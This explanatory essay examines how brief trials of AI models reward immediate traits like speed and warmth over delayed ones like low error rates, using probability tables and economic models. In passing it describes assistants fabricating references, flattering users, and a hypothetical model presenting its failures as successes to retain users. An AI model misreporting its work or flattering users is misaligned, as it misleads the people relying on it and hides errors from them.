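# How short trial periods shape which AI model behaviours the market rewards

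## What is a short trial of an AI model, and what can it show?

People usually choose an AI model after using it briefly. A short trial is any such use after which a person or firm chooses, rates or pays for a model, whether it lasts for one question, an evening or a few weeks at work. Users can see some behaviours, such as a model's speed and manner, within the first minute, but they need many uses to see others, such as how often it makes a serious mistake. If buyers decide based on what they see early, the market may favour models that make a good first impression over those that work well over time, and developers may build accordingly.

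Suppose a physiotherapist wants help with a leaflet on back pain. One evening she gives the same request to two free assistants. One answers within seconds, praises her outline and supplies six neat references. The other takes longer and reports that it found no study supporting one of her claims. She keeps the quick, warm one. A month later, when the leaflet is already in the waiting room, a colleague looks up one of the references and finds that the article doesn't exist. She could have caught the invented reference on the first evening by looking up all six, but then the assistant would have saved her little work.

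### Search, experience and credence

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good before paying for it, but an experience good only by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as repairs, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even afterwards.

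*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts with what a garage's customer can and cannot observe. The driver can tell whether the car runs again. If it does, the driver cannot tell whether the engine needed replacing or only adjusting, and may not know whether the mechanic fitted the part on the bill. The problem is smaller when the buyer has expertise. The same article cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. An AI coding tool can put its user in the driver's position. Any user can see that the program works again, but would need to know how to program to notice that the tool rewrote forty lines to fix one.

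The labels suit individual attributes better than whole products, as *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) argued for search and experience. A single AI model has attributes of every kind. The physiotherapist could have read the price and usage limits before trying either assistant. She learned about speed and tone by using them both. She may never learn whether the exercises in the leaflet suited the patients who followed them, since back pain improves and worsens for many reasons.

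Even the part of quality that use does reveal is harder to learn for AI than for wine. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out that an AI product's quality is uncertain from task to task, and not only relative to other products. His model places tasks along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and has to interpolate between them. For a task x between two known points a and b, the uncertainty of its answer is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a), which is zero at either point and rises to a quarter of the gap's length halfway across. The user sees general signals of quality, such as benchmark scores, but not where the gaps are. A good answer on one task is therefore some evidence about similar tasks and very little about distant ones. Gans uses a line to keep the algebra simple; real tasks do not lie on one, but someone on a trial faces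 the same difficulty.

There is direct experimental evidence for the credence part. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them in 48% of cases, against 38% for the helpful one. The questions were deliberately hard (an earlier group had got 47% of them right), so participants had little knowledge to check the answers against. Still, experience alone did not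 expose an assistant that was wrong every time, which is far easier to detect than one that errs now and then.

Outside the laboratory, many users get no such feedback. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit users who had asked AI models legal questions. A minority checked the advice by comparing several models, and some asked other Reddit users about it before acting. The paper also describes people who acted on advice purely because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them.

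### The forms a trial takes

The shortest trial is a vote on one exchange. On Arena, the public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation doesn't influence the result, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) note in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a variant in which the company interrupts users during ordinary chats and asks them to compare their current model's reply with one from a randomly chosen rival.

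A voter in such a comparison sees two answers and how they arrive, which is weak evidence of which model is more accurate. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had an AI judge score the accuracy of 256,634 Arena answers from 2024 and 2025 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among the 20 models with the most answers, average scores ranged from 6.5 to 8.8, but differences between these averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores. The rest was variation among answers from the same model. Some of it must come from differences in prompt difficulty, and some presumably comes from the judge. Even so, a voter who correctly picks the more accurate answer will often have chosen the model that is less accurate on average.

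A first session lasts longer, from a few minutes to an evening. The user can ask follow-up questions, push back, and see whether the model keeps to an instruction. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on the AI in the first conversations and relied on it less only after they saw evidence of error, which suggests that people do not start out suspicious.

Many first sessions take place on a service's free tier. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared five assistants and found that none sets a time limit on free use. However, free users mostly get a smaller, faster model, with limited access to the stronger one, and the free version loses track of long chats sooner. ChatGPT accepted about twelve pages of text on the free plan, forty on a paid plan and two hundred and fifty on the most expensive. A free tier can therefore make the paid product seem better or worse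 than it is, because the user may be trying a different model. A buying guide, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude (December 2026)* (2026), advises undecided readers to use three free versions for a week, since "you will soon have a favourite". The same guide notes that Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model from the developer Anthropic, comes only with the top plans or for extra payment, so a week on the free version of Claude does not test that model.

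A timed free trial gives users the paid product for a fixed number of days, after which they must pay to keep using it. They use the model that is for sale on real tasks, several times. The trial doesn't show what happens after it ends, such as when a colleague looks up a reference the model supplied.

In a company pilot, a group of employees uses a model for some weeks before the firm decides on a contract. The work is real and colleagues read each other's output, so there are more chances to notice a mistake than at home. A firm can also record results instead of relying on impressions, if it decides beforehand what to measure. The firm's choice may also affect what employees use outside work. In the survey behind PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty*, 78% of employees whose employer provided an AI platform also used it outside work, though some of them would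 have used it anyway.

Many people never compare models. Survey work by the trade publication PYMNTS (2026) found that heavy users try several assistants for different tasks, while lighter users settle on one familiar tool. For lighter users, the trial tests whether the first assistant they try is good enough.

### Which behaviours show, and when

An immediate trait is a behaviour that a user can judge during the exchange, while a delayed trait is one whose value shows only over many uses or after its consequences appear. The table lists eight behaviours by when an ordinary user could judge them.

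| Behaviour | When it becomes visible | What the user needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | During the first answer | A moment's wait |
| Fluency | During the first answer | A reading of the text |
| Agreement with the user | Within the first exchange | A reading of the text; an outside opinion to tell whether the user deserved it |
| Confident tone | During the first answer | A reading of the text; the right answer to tell whether the confidence had grounds |
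| Rate of serious errors | After many uses | Independent checks across many tasks |
| Honest reporting of failure | After the model has failed at something | A way to find out about the failure without the model's report |
| Maintainable code | Weeks or months later | An attempt by someone to change the program |
| Effect on the user's own judgement | Months later or never | Some idea of how the user would have decided alone |

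Agreement and confidence are hard to judge in a short trial because a user notices them immediately but finds out only later whether they were justified. Praise for an outline, for example, is useful feedback if the outline is good and flattery if it is poor.

Immediate traits can be useful. A fast answer saves time, and a clear one is easier to use and check. But people do not reward every immediate trait, and speed is one example. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used random assignment built into compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Arena. When a prompt had come up before, the site randomly either generated a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or displayed a stored one all at once. Across 265 texts that appeared in both ways, the same wording won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also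 called the instant version more superficial and more often incorrect. However, each doubling of the wait for a first exchange cut the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, an effect the votes did not capture.

Users do not always prefer a more agreeable model. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, some with help from a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the user's first leaning than one against it. In a version instructed to flatter more, the gap was 59 points. Users found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence on reuse was weak. The paper suggests that existing models may already provide close to the amount of validation people like best,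 not that people dislike validation.

Immediate and delayed traits may also go together. The Arena voters whom Fradkin and colleagues studied valued accuracy above any other attribute of an answer, although style also mattered. Models with higher benchmark scores gave more accurate answers on average (correlation 0.66). If the skill that produces a good first answer also lowers the rate of serious errors, a buyer who goes by first impressions will often end up with the more reliable model. First impressions are a poorer guide when the model with the better immediate traits has worse delayed ones, for instance when two models are similarly skilled but one replies more warmly and the other is more candid about what it failed to do.

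### The claim and the channels of selection

The idea that short trials favour the wrong behaviours consists of three links:

1. A short trial reveals some traits more fully than others.
2. Buyers, voters and raters act on the traits that the trial reveals.
3. Developers respond by building and launching models that do well in such trials.

The claim needs all three links to hold, but each can fail without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Delayed traits might leave early signs, such as how a model handles a question it cannot answer. Buyers might discount a good first impression and wait for reviews or a colleague's experience. Developers might keep to their own reliability tests despite the incentive to sell quickly, or they might earn most of their money from customers who check reliability.

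Selection is the process by which users' verdicts change which models people buy, which models rank highly in public rankings, and which ones developers launch or train further on feedback. Purchases are the most familiar of these channels, but the narrowest for households. The Bank of America Institute found that about 3% of the bank's household customers paid for AI services in 2026, with median spending of $20 in February. A purchase also doesn't always mean that a rival lost a customer. Michigan Public (2026) describes a user who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together.

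People who pay nothing can still influence buyers through public rankings such as Arena's leaderboard, which is based on users' votes. Someone who picks a model from the top of the leaderboard may skip a trial and rely instead on the votes of many strangers, most of whom saw a single exchange. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 French votes, makes clear that such rankings measure what people prefer and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability. Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang gave an early demonstration of this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), where the order of the models changed after they adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

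Training on human feedback adjusts a model to produce more of the answers people rate highly. The ratings change the model for all its users, including those who would have judged differently. The date and form of the ratings also matter. In their study of Arena voters, Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Across all the unchanged pairs in their data, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. A developer who trains on "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years is mixing two standards, while records of which answer people preferred are more consistent over time.

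## How much can twenty tasks tell a user about reliability?

Twenty tasks are plenty for judging a model's tone or speed, but they give a user much less information about how often it makes a serious error.

### The chance of a clean trial

Suppose a model makes a serious error on a share p of tasks, and errors on different tasks are independent. Its chance of avoiding a serious error is 1 − p on one task and (1 − p)ⁿ across n tasks.

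If a model makes serious errors on 2% of tasks, the chance of seeing none in twenty tasks is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. About two thirds of users would therefore finish the trial without meeting a serious error. The other third would overestimate the error rate, because even one error in twenty is 5%, two and a half times the true rate. No user could observe the true rate, because the only possible results from twenty tasks are 0%, 5%, 10% and so on.

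The calculation assumes that users notice every error. If they notice only a third of them during the trial, the rate of noticed errors falls to 0.67%, and 87% of users notice none.

A trial with no errors rules out very unreliable models. Surgeons face the same question when a new operation has so far caused no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting zero deaths that the true rate could still be as high as 3/n after n patients, a bound known as the rule of three. The bound is the error rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

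The shortcut is meant for more than 30 cases, but for twenty it gives 15%, close to the exact answer of 14%. After twenty flawless tasks, a user therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model fails on about one task in seven. The table gives the same calculation for other trial lengths.

| Tasks | Chance of no error if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 5% | Highest rate a clean trial leaves open (95% confidence) |
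|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% | 45% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% | 14% |
| 60 | 55% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 150 | 22% | 5% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 1% |

Real trials often contain less information than the table implies, because people repeat the same kinds of task. Suppose a user's twenty tasks are five kinds of task done four times each, and the model either always succeeds or always fails on a given kind. The trial then gives only as much information as five separate tasks. If the model fails on 2% of kinds, 90% of such users see no error. Gans's picture of AI competence as scattered points with gaps between them suggests that something like this is common. Real cases will fall between full repetition and full independence.

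### Telling two models apart

Most people on a trial want to know which of two models to keep. Suppose one fails on 1% of tasks and the other on 5%, a difference that would matter a lot over a year of work. Over twenty tasks each, the better model has an 82% chance of no failures and the worse one has a 36% chance, so both look perfect in about 29% of trials.

The trial still helps a user choose. The better model makes fewer errors in 57% of trials, the two tie in 36%, and the worse model makes fewer in 7%. A user who counted errors and tossed a coin after a tie would choose the better model about three times in four. But that user would have to notice every error, and in practice users are more likely to break a tie by choosing the model with the nicer manner than by tossing a coin.

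A statistician who wanted a dependable answer would usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of tasks needed per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and 0.84 from the power. For error rates of 1% and 5%, n is about 280. At five tasks a day, that is eight weeks of daily use for each model. Because the difference between the rates is squared, similar models take far longer to separate: 1% against 2% needs about 2,300 tasks each. A tester can manage with fewer by choosing tasks on which models tend to fail, but someone on an ordinary trial uses whatever work the week brings.

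Even months of use may not show a user which of two models is more reliable, but an evening is enough to learn which is quicker or friendlier, because every exchange provides evidence about speed and tone. If one model answers faster than the other nine times out of ten, it has a 99% chance of being faster in at least three of five side-by-side tasks.

A user can also bring outside information to the trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on estimating the rate of events that have not yet happened, recommends using everything known beforehand. It warns that adopting the 95% upper limit out of caution can backfire when people base further decisions on it. A user who assumed a 14% error rate for every model that completed twenty tasks without an error would reject nearly all of them, including good ones.

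Bayes' rule shows how much a clean trial should change a user's mind. If a user thinks a model is equally likely to have a 1% or a 5% failure rate, twenty clean tasks raise the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to 70%. If independent tests had already convinced the user that this probability was only 20%, the same trial would raise it to 36%, and the 5% rate would still be more likely. The trial provides the same evidence in both cases, but that evidence is too weak to override a well-founded earlier opinion.

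### Rarity, delay and skill

Users miss serious errors because the errors are rare, because their consequences come late, or because the user lacks the skill to recognise them. A longer trial helps with some of these problems more than others.

A longer trial helps most with finding rare errors. If a model fails on 2% of tasks, a user has an even chance of seeing at least one failure after 35 tasks and a 95% chance after 149. A heavy user could complete that many tasks within a month or two.

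When errors take time to surface, the number of weeks in a trial matters as well as the number of tasks. Suppose a user does five tasks a week and a bad result takes three weeks to surface. At the end of a four-week trial she has done twenty tasks, but only the five from the first week have had time to show errors. If the error rate is 2%, her chance of having seen no error is 90%, rather than the 67% it would be if errors surfaced immediately. Extending the trial to eight weeks lowers it to 60%. She could also stop after the twentieth task and wait three weeks, which would lower it to 67%. Neither option is practical when the consequence takes a year to appear, as it may with a contract clause or the structure of a large program. She may revise her opinion then, but long after she has paid, voted or recommended the model to a colleague.

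Lack of skill is the hardest of the three to overcome with a longer trial. People usually catch the kinds of error they understand and miss other kinds every time. Tripling the number of tasks would make up for a one-in-three chance of noticing an error only if that chance were the same for every error. A user who cannot read code won't see a security flaw in it even after two thousand tasks. She also counts each flawed program as a success, so a longer trial makes her more confident but no better informed. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, errors were common, yet people without feedback still often believed the assistant that was always wrong.

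Someone who has the skill to check answers but not the time is in the same position during the trial, except that she can improve it, for instance by checking a few answers thoroughly instead of glancing at them all.

### How people judge from small samples

The calculations so far describe what a careful user could conclude. Psychologists have studied how people actually choose when they learn the odds by trying something out instead of reading them. They call these choices decisions from experience.

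In the best-known experiment, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between two gambles, drawn from six problems (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, 2004). Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its payoffs, before making one choice for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, a slightly larger loss on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who tried the buttons.

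The students had stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. Across the problems, 78% of those who learned by trying saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability predicts, and their choices followed what they had seen. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent outcomes also counted for more. Those from the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of choices, and those from the first half predicted 59%. Averaged over the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people who learn from experience choose as if they gave rare events too little weight.

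Later work has mostly upheld the difference in choices but disputed its cause. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the original data and ran a similar experiment with 46 students, who also estimated the odds. Their estimates closely matched what they had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Most choices also fitted prospect theory when the calculation used the odds each student had seen. Prospect theory is the standard psychological account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. On this reading, the students judged their evidence sensibly but had collected too little for it to be representative.

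The effect was also smaller on average than the first experiment suggested. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets. People who could stop when they liked drew a median of 20 times, and in 36% of cases they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. The average gap between choices from reading and choices from experience was 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and close to zero on the same measure when both were risky. Since every AI model makes mistakes, choosing between two of them is more like choosing between two risky options. Choosing between an AI model and a trusted human expert may be closer to choosing between a risky option and a safe one, if the expert makes few enough errors.

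Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes of the gap in one experiment with 198 people. The gambles were decks of cards. Some participants read what a deck contained, some turned over all 40 cards, and some saw only 18, so rare cards always came up more or less often than their share of the deck. Seeing too few of the rare cards was the only cause that had a statistically significant effect by itself. People who had seen the whole deck generally overweighted rare outcomes, though there were signs that imperfect memory also contributed to the gap. Aydogan and Gao (2016), in *Are Black Swans Ignored*, likewise found that experience weakened the usual overweighting of small probabilities without reversing it.

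Too little experience doesn't explain one result. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023), 250 people made 288 choices each and saw after every choice what both options would have paid. In the second half of the experiment, after seeing the rare outcomes repeatedly, they still chose the gamble 79% of the time when the options were a 10% chance of losing 40 points and a certain loss of 4. The average loss was the same for both options, so neither choice was a mistake, but the strong preference suggests that people gave the rare loss little weight. In a comparison gamble whose rare bad outcome was a payoff of zero, people took the risk 91% of the time. A rare outcome that stands out as the worst of all therefore gets somewhat more attention, though in this experiment not enough to change most choices.

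The main lesson for AI trials is that users' judgements depend on the evidence they collect. A user who has seen no errors in twenty tasks can think well of the model without being careless or biased. Learning is also easier in the experiments than in ordinary use, because the outcome appears immediately as a number of points, and people need no skill to recognise it. The experiments test only the effect of rarity, yet about a third of the samples in the meta-analysis still missed at least one possible outcome.

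### Dropping a good model too soon

A small sample can also make a reliable model look bad, and this mistake is harder to correct. Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that anyone who learns by repeating what worked becomes biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. A learner who stops trying an option gets no evidence that the first impression was wrong. They called this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sat on a hot stove and then, as Fujikawa recalls in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, would never jump even on a cold one.

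Suppose users drop a model the first time they notice a serious error. Within twenty tasks, 18% of the people trying the 1% model would drop it, while 36% of those trying the 5% model would keep it. Over the next sixty tasks, 95% of the users who wrongly kept the worse model would run into an error. Those who wrongly dropped the better model see no more of its work, so they have no reason to change their minds. This asymmetry depends on users noticing errors. If they notice only a third of them, 36% of those who kept the worse model would still have seen nothing wrong after the extra sixty tasks.

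More patience would protect good models, but Denrell and March point out that it also makes the learner persist longer with bad options. In the AI example, if users waited for a second error before leaving, only 2% would drop the model with a 1% error rate within twenty tasks, but 74% would keep the one with a 5% error rate. With so few tasks, any rule that reduces one of these mistakes increases the other.

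The effect can appear even when people don't abandon a model altogether. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners who keep using the option they think is worse, but less often, such as someone who pays for two assistants and gives most of the work to the favourite. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective version, in which the same asymmetry affects valuations that many people share. A poor early rating could keep new users away from a model and so prevent the later ratings that would correct it. Arena's blind voting guards against this to some extent, because voters cannot avoid a model that once disappointed them. Frequent releases may also help, if a new version gives people a reason to try again.

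When users leave after the first error they see, models that report their failures are also at a disadvantage. Suppose two models both fail on 2% of tasks. The first reports every failure, while the second presents its failures as successes, and its users notice a third of them. After twenty tasks, 33% of the first model's users know of a failure, compared with 13% of the second's. If all of them left at that point, the first model would lose more than two and a half times as many users as the second, despite failing no more often.

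## What will sellers build when buyers decide quickly?

If users leave at the first failure they notice, a developer can keep more of them by making its model fail less often or by making the failures harder to notice. Which is more profitable depends on what each costs and on how much of the developer's income comes from people who have used the model long enough to tell the difference. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly for teachers, builders and doctors, and their models lead to different conclusions about whether competition solves it.

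### Effort follows measurement

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for results makes people work harder, and when a job has several parts, it also changes which parts they work on. If a school pays its teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality, or worn-out machines.

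Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate their central result with a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder neglects these unmeasured things entirely, and that the builder finds an hour of any task equally burdensome. Any bonus for punctuality then makes the builder drop the unmeasured work, because an hour spent on it earns nothing extra. The homeowner therefore does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the client asks.

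Buyers of AI cannot offer this kind of fixed fee, because no single buyer decides how a developer earns its money. When thousands of people each choose the model that impressed them in a trial, together they pay developers a bonus for making a good impression, even if none of them wants to.

Another remedy is to let the people doing the work own the long-term value that the unmeasured part of it creates. Fast-food chains pay managers of company-owned restaurants a salary, typically with no bonus for sales or profit, but let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that franchisees also own the long-term value of their restaurants, which gives them a reason not to ruin it to raise this month's sales. An AI developer is more like a franchisee than a salaried manager because it owns its brand. But a brand protects buyers only if later customers can tell that quality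 has slipped.

### A small model of the choice

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A seller chooses how much immediate quality v to provide, such as speed and fluency, and how much delayed quality h, such as a low rate of serious errors. Providing them costs (v² + h²)/2 + γvh. Because v and h are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, is positive if work on one quality makes the other more expensive and negative if it makes the other cheaper.

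In a trial, buyers see all of v but only a share λ of h, so first sales bring in v + λh. Later revenue depends on full quality and brings in δ(v + h), where δ is its weight relative to first sales. The seller's profit is

(v + λh) + δ(v + h) − (v² + h²)/2 − γvh

Take γ = 0 first. A small increase in v earns 1 + δ per unit and costs v, so the seller stops at v = 1 + δ. By the same reasoning it stops at h = λ + δ. The ratio of delayed to immediate quality is therefore

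h/v = (λ + δ)/(1 + δ)

Buyers in this model value the two qualities equally, so the efficient ratio is 1. Suppose a trial reveals a tenth of delayed quality (λ = 0.1). A seller with no later revenue chooses a ratio of 0.10. The ratio rises to 0.28 if later revenue is worth a quarter of first sales (δ = 0.25), and to 0.78 if it is worth three times first sales (δ = 3). A more revealing trial raises the ratio most when later revenue is small. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts the ratio from 0.28 to 0.60 when δ is 0.25, but only from 0.78 to 0.88 when δ is 3.

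When the two qualities interact, a further unit of v costs v + γh and a further unit of h costs h + γv. Writing ρ for the ratio without interaction, the seller now chooses

h/v = (ρ − γ)/(1 − γρ)

or no delayed quality at all if γ is at least as large as ρ. The table gives the ratio for λ = 0.1. The efficient ratio is still 1 in every case.

| Weight of later revenue (δ) | Qualities help each other (γ = −0.5) | No interaction (γ = 0) | Mild competition (γ = 0.2) | Strong competition (γ = 0.5) |
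|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

If improving one quality also helps improve the other, even a seller who never expects to see the customer again provides a fair amount of delayed quality as a by-product. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion about teachers: rewarding test scores makes more sense if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

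The sign of γ probably differs between AI traits. A more capable model tends to write better first answers and make fewer serious errors, so spending on general capability improves both. But checking an answer before giving it takes time, and honestly reporting that half the task failed makes a worse impression than claiming success. For traits like these, γ is more likely to be positive.

The model assumes that customers eventually see all of h, which overstates how much they learn about the credence part of quality. If returning customers still see only 30% of it, then with δ = 3 the ratio is (0.1 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.25 instead of 0.78, so repeat custom does little to reward quality that customers never learn to judge.

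### Selling on anecdotes

An extreme case is a product with no delayed quality at all. *The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006) models healers whose treatments do nothing. Patients are equally likely to recover with or without treatment, so rational patients would buy nothing. Spiegler's patients instead rely on anecdotes. Each asks one former patient of each healer how the treatment went, and concludes that the healer always succeeds if that person recovered and always fails if they didn't. Patients then choose the cheapest healer they have heard good things about.

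If one in five patients recovers without effective treatment, one in five former patients has a success story to tell, even when the treatment was worthless. In a town with five healers selling such treatments, 67% of patients hear at least one success story and pay for treatment.

More healers mean more success stories, but they also compete more on price. Spiegler found that patients' loss can rise or fall as the number of healers grows. A version of the pricing game in *Becoming a bad doctor* (Szech, 2011) shows this pattern if patients expect no recovery without treatment. The treatments are useless however many healers there are, but the price changes. With a one-in-five recovery rate, the average payment per patient is 20% of the value of a cure with one healer. It rises to 41% with four or five healers, then falls to 27% with ten and 6% with twenty.

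AI models most resemble quack treatments when they give advice on problems that often go away by themselves, such as the back-pain exercises in the physiotherapist's leaflet. The comparison is imperfect, since most users try a model more than once.

Szech extended the model to doctors who do cure people, at different rates. Even the worst earn a profit. Suppose one doctor cures 90% of patients and the other 30%. The better doctor is the only one with a good report for 63% of patients (0.9 × 0.7). That doctor earns more by charging those patients a high price than by competing for the rest, which leaves the weaker doctor room to undercut. If a cure is worth 1, the better doctor earns 0.63 per patient in the market and the weaker one 0.21. If the better doctor competed hard on price, the weaker one could be sure of only 0.03.

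When doctors can choose their own cure rate at no cost, up to some ceiling above 50%, one chooses the ceiling and all the others choose 50%. A higher rate would win the others more recommendations, but more of their patients would also have a good report of the top doctor, and they would lose more in the resulting price war than they gained from the extra patients. Szech points out that a fixed price removes this reason to hold back quality. Users pay nothing for free versions of AI models or to vote on Arena, so developers don't have this reason there.

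Competition can also do harm when sellers do not know exactly how good their rivals are. In *Welfare in Markets where Consumers Rely on Word of Mouth* (Szech, 2011), better healers may charge more, in which case patients who pick the cheapest recommended healer get the worst one recommended. If cure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 33% of patients recover with one healer in the market, 51% with three and 38% with ten. A few extra healers help because more patients find someone with a good report, but adding more mostly brings in cheap, poor healers who got lucky with one former patient.

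Sampling can also mislead buyers about a product with many parts. In *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2005), customers compare banks' fees for one service, picked at random, and choose the bank that charges least for it. On average, banks pass half of the possible benefit on to customers, however many banks there are. Adding banks only makes the terms more uneven across services. With two banks, the terms range evenly from worst to best. With six, each bank gives customers the entire benefit on about 49% of services and at most about a tenth of it on the rest. A bank with excellent terms on half its services wins more of these customers than one with decent terms on all of them.

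Gans explained the uneven competence of AI models as a technical limit. Spiegler's model of banks suggests that developers might also have little commercial reason to even it out. This result depends on customers not knowing which services they will need. If each customer checks the one service she will use, the model becomes ordinary price competition and she gets the whole benefit. Trying an AI model on her regular work therefore puts a buyer in a much better position than asking it a riddle.

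Sellers of good products do not always want better-informed buyers. In Szech's market for doctors, no doctor gains from revealing their true cure rate, because patients who have heard a success story about that doctor already believe the rate is 100%. McGuire (1983) modelled physicians whose patients learn about quality only through treatment and come to trust those who have served them well. In his model, too many incompetent physicians stay in practice, and even the competent ones may oppose steps to inform patients about quality.

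### Repeat custom and the price of honesty

The main reason to expect correction is that most sellers hope to sell to the same people again. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the prospect of future sales is enough to keep quality high if no court enforces the seller's promises. They assumed, in buyers' favour, that everyone knows who made each product and that a buyer who gets a bad one immediately tells all the others. A seller who cheats once therefore loses every future sale of the better product.

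Even this does not guarantee quality. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of producing good quality, an honest seller earns nothing above that cost and so loses nothing when buyers leave, while a cheat profits once by selling poor quality at the same price. Sellers stay honest only if the price includes a margin and the margin on future sales is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler add that this margin has to be larger if buyers share information imperfectly or forget it, or if uninformed new buyers keep arriving.

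Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out the size of the margin. In the simplest case of the model, which appears in Shapiro's 1980 working paper, buyers judge each seller by the quality it supplied in the previous period. The price of a product of quality q must then be

p(q) = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

where c(q) is the cost of that quality, c(q₀) is the cost of the lowest quality on sale and r is the rate at which the seller discounts income one period away. The seller could save c(q) − c(q₀) by cutting quality, and the margin makes up for giving up that saving.

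The paper also shows what happens when buyers learn more slowly. If they discover quality only after n periods, (1 + r)ⁿ − 1 replaces r. If they have only a certain chance of detecting quality in each period, r is divided by that chance.

Suppose a careful AI model costs $15 a month per user to provide, and a careless one that looks the same in a trial costs $5. The table shows how far above $15 the monthly price must be to keep the developer careful. A rate of 1% a month describes a patient developer in a stable market. A rate of 10% describes one that expects its reputation to lose value soon, perhaps because a rival's next release will make today's models irrelevant.

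| When buyers discover a cut in quality | Margin at 1% a month | Margin at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| With a one-in-three chance each month | $0.30 | $3.00 |
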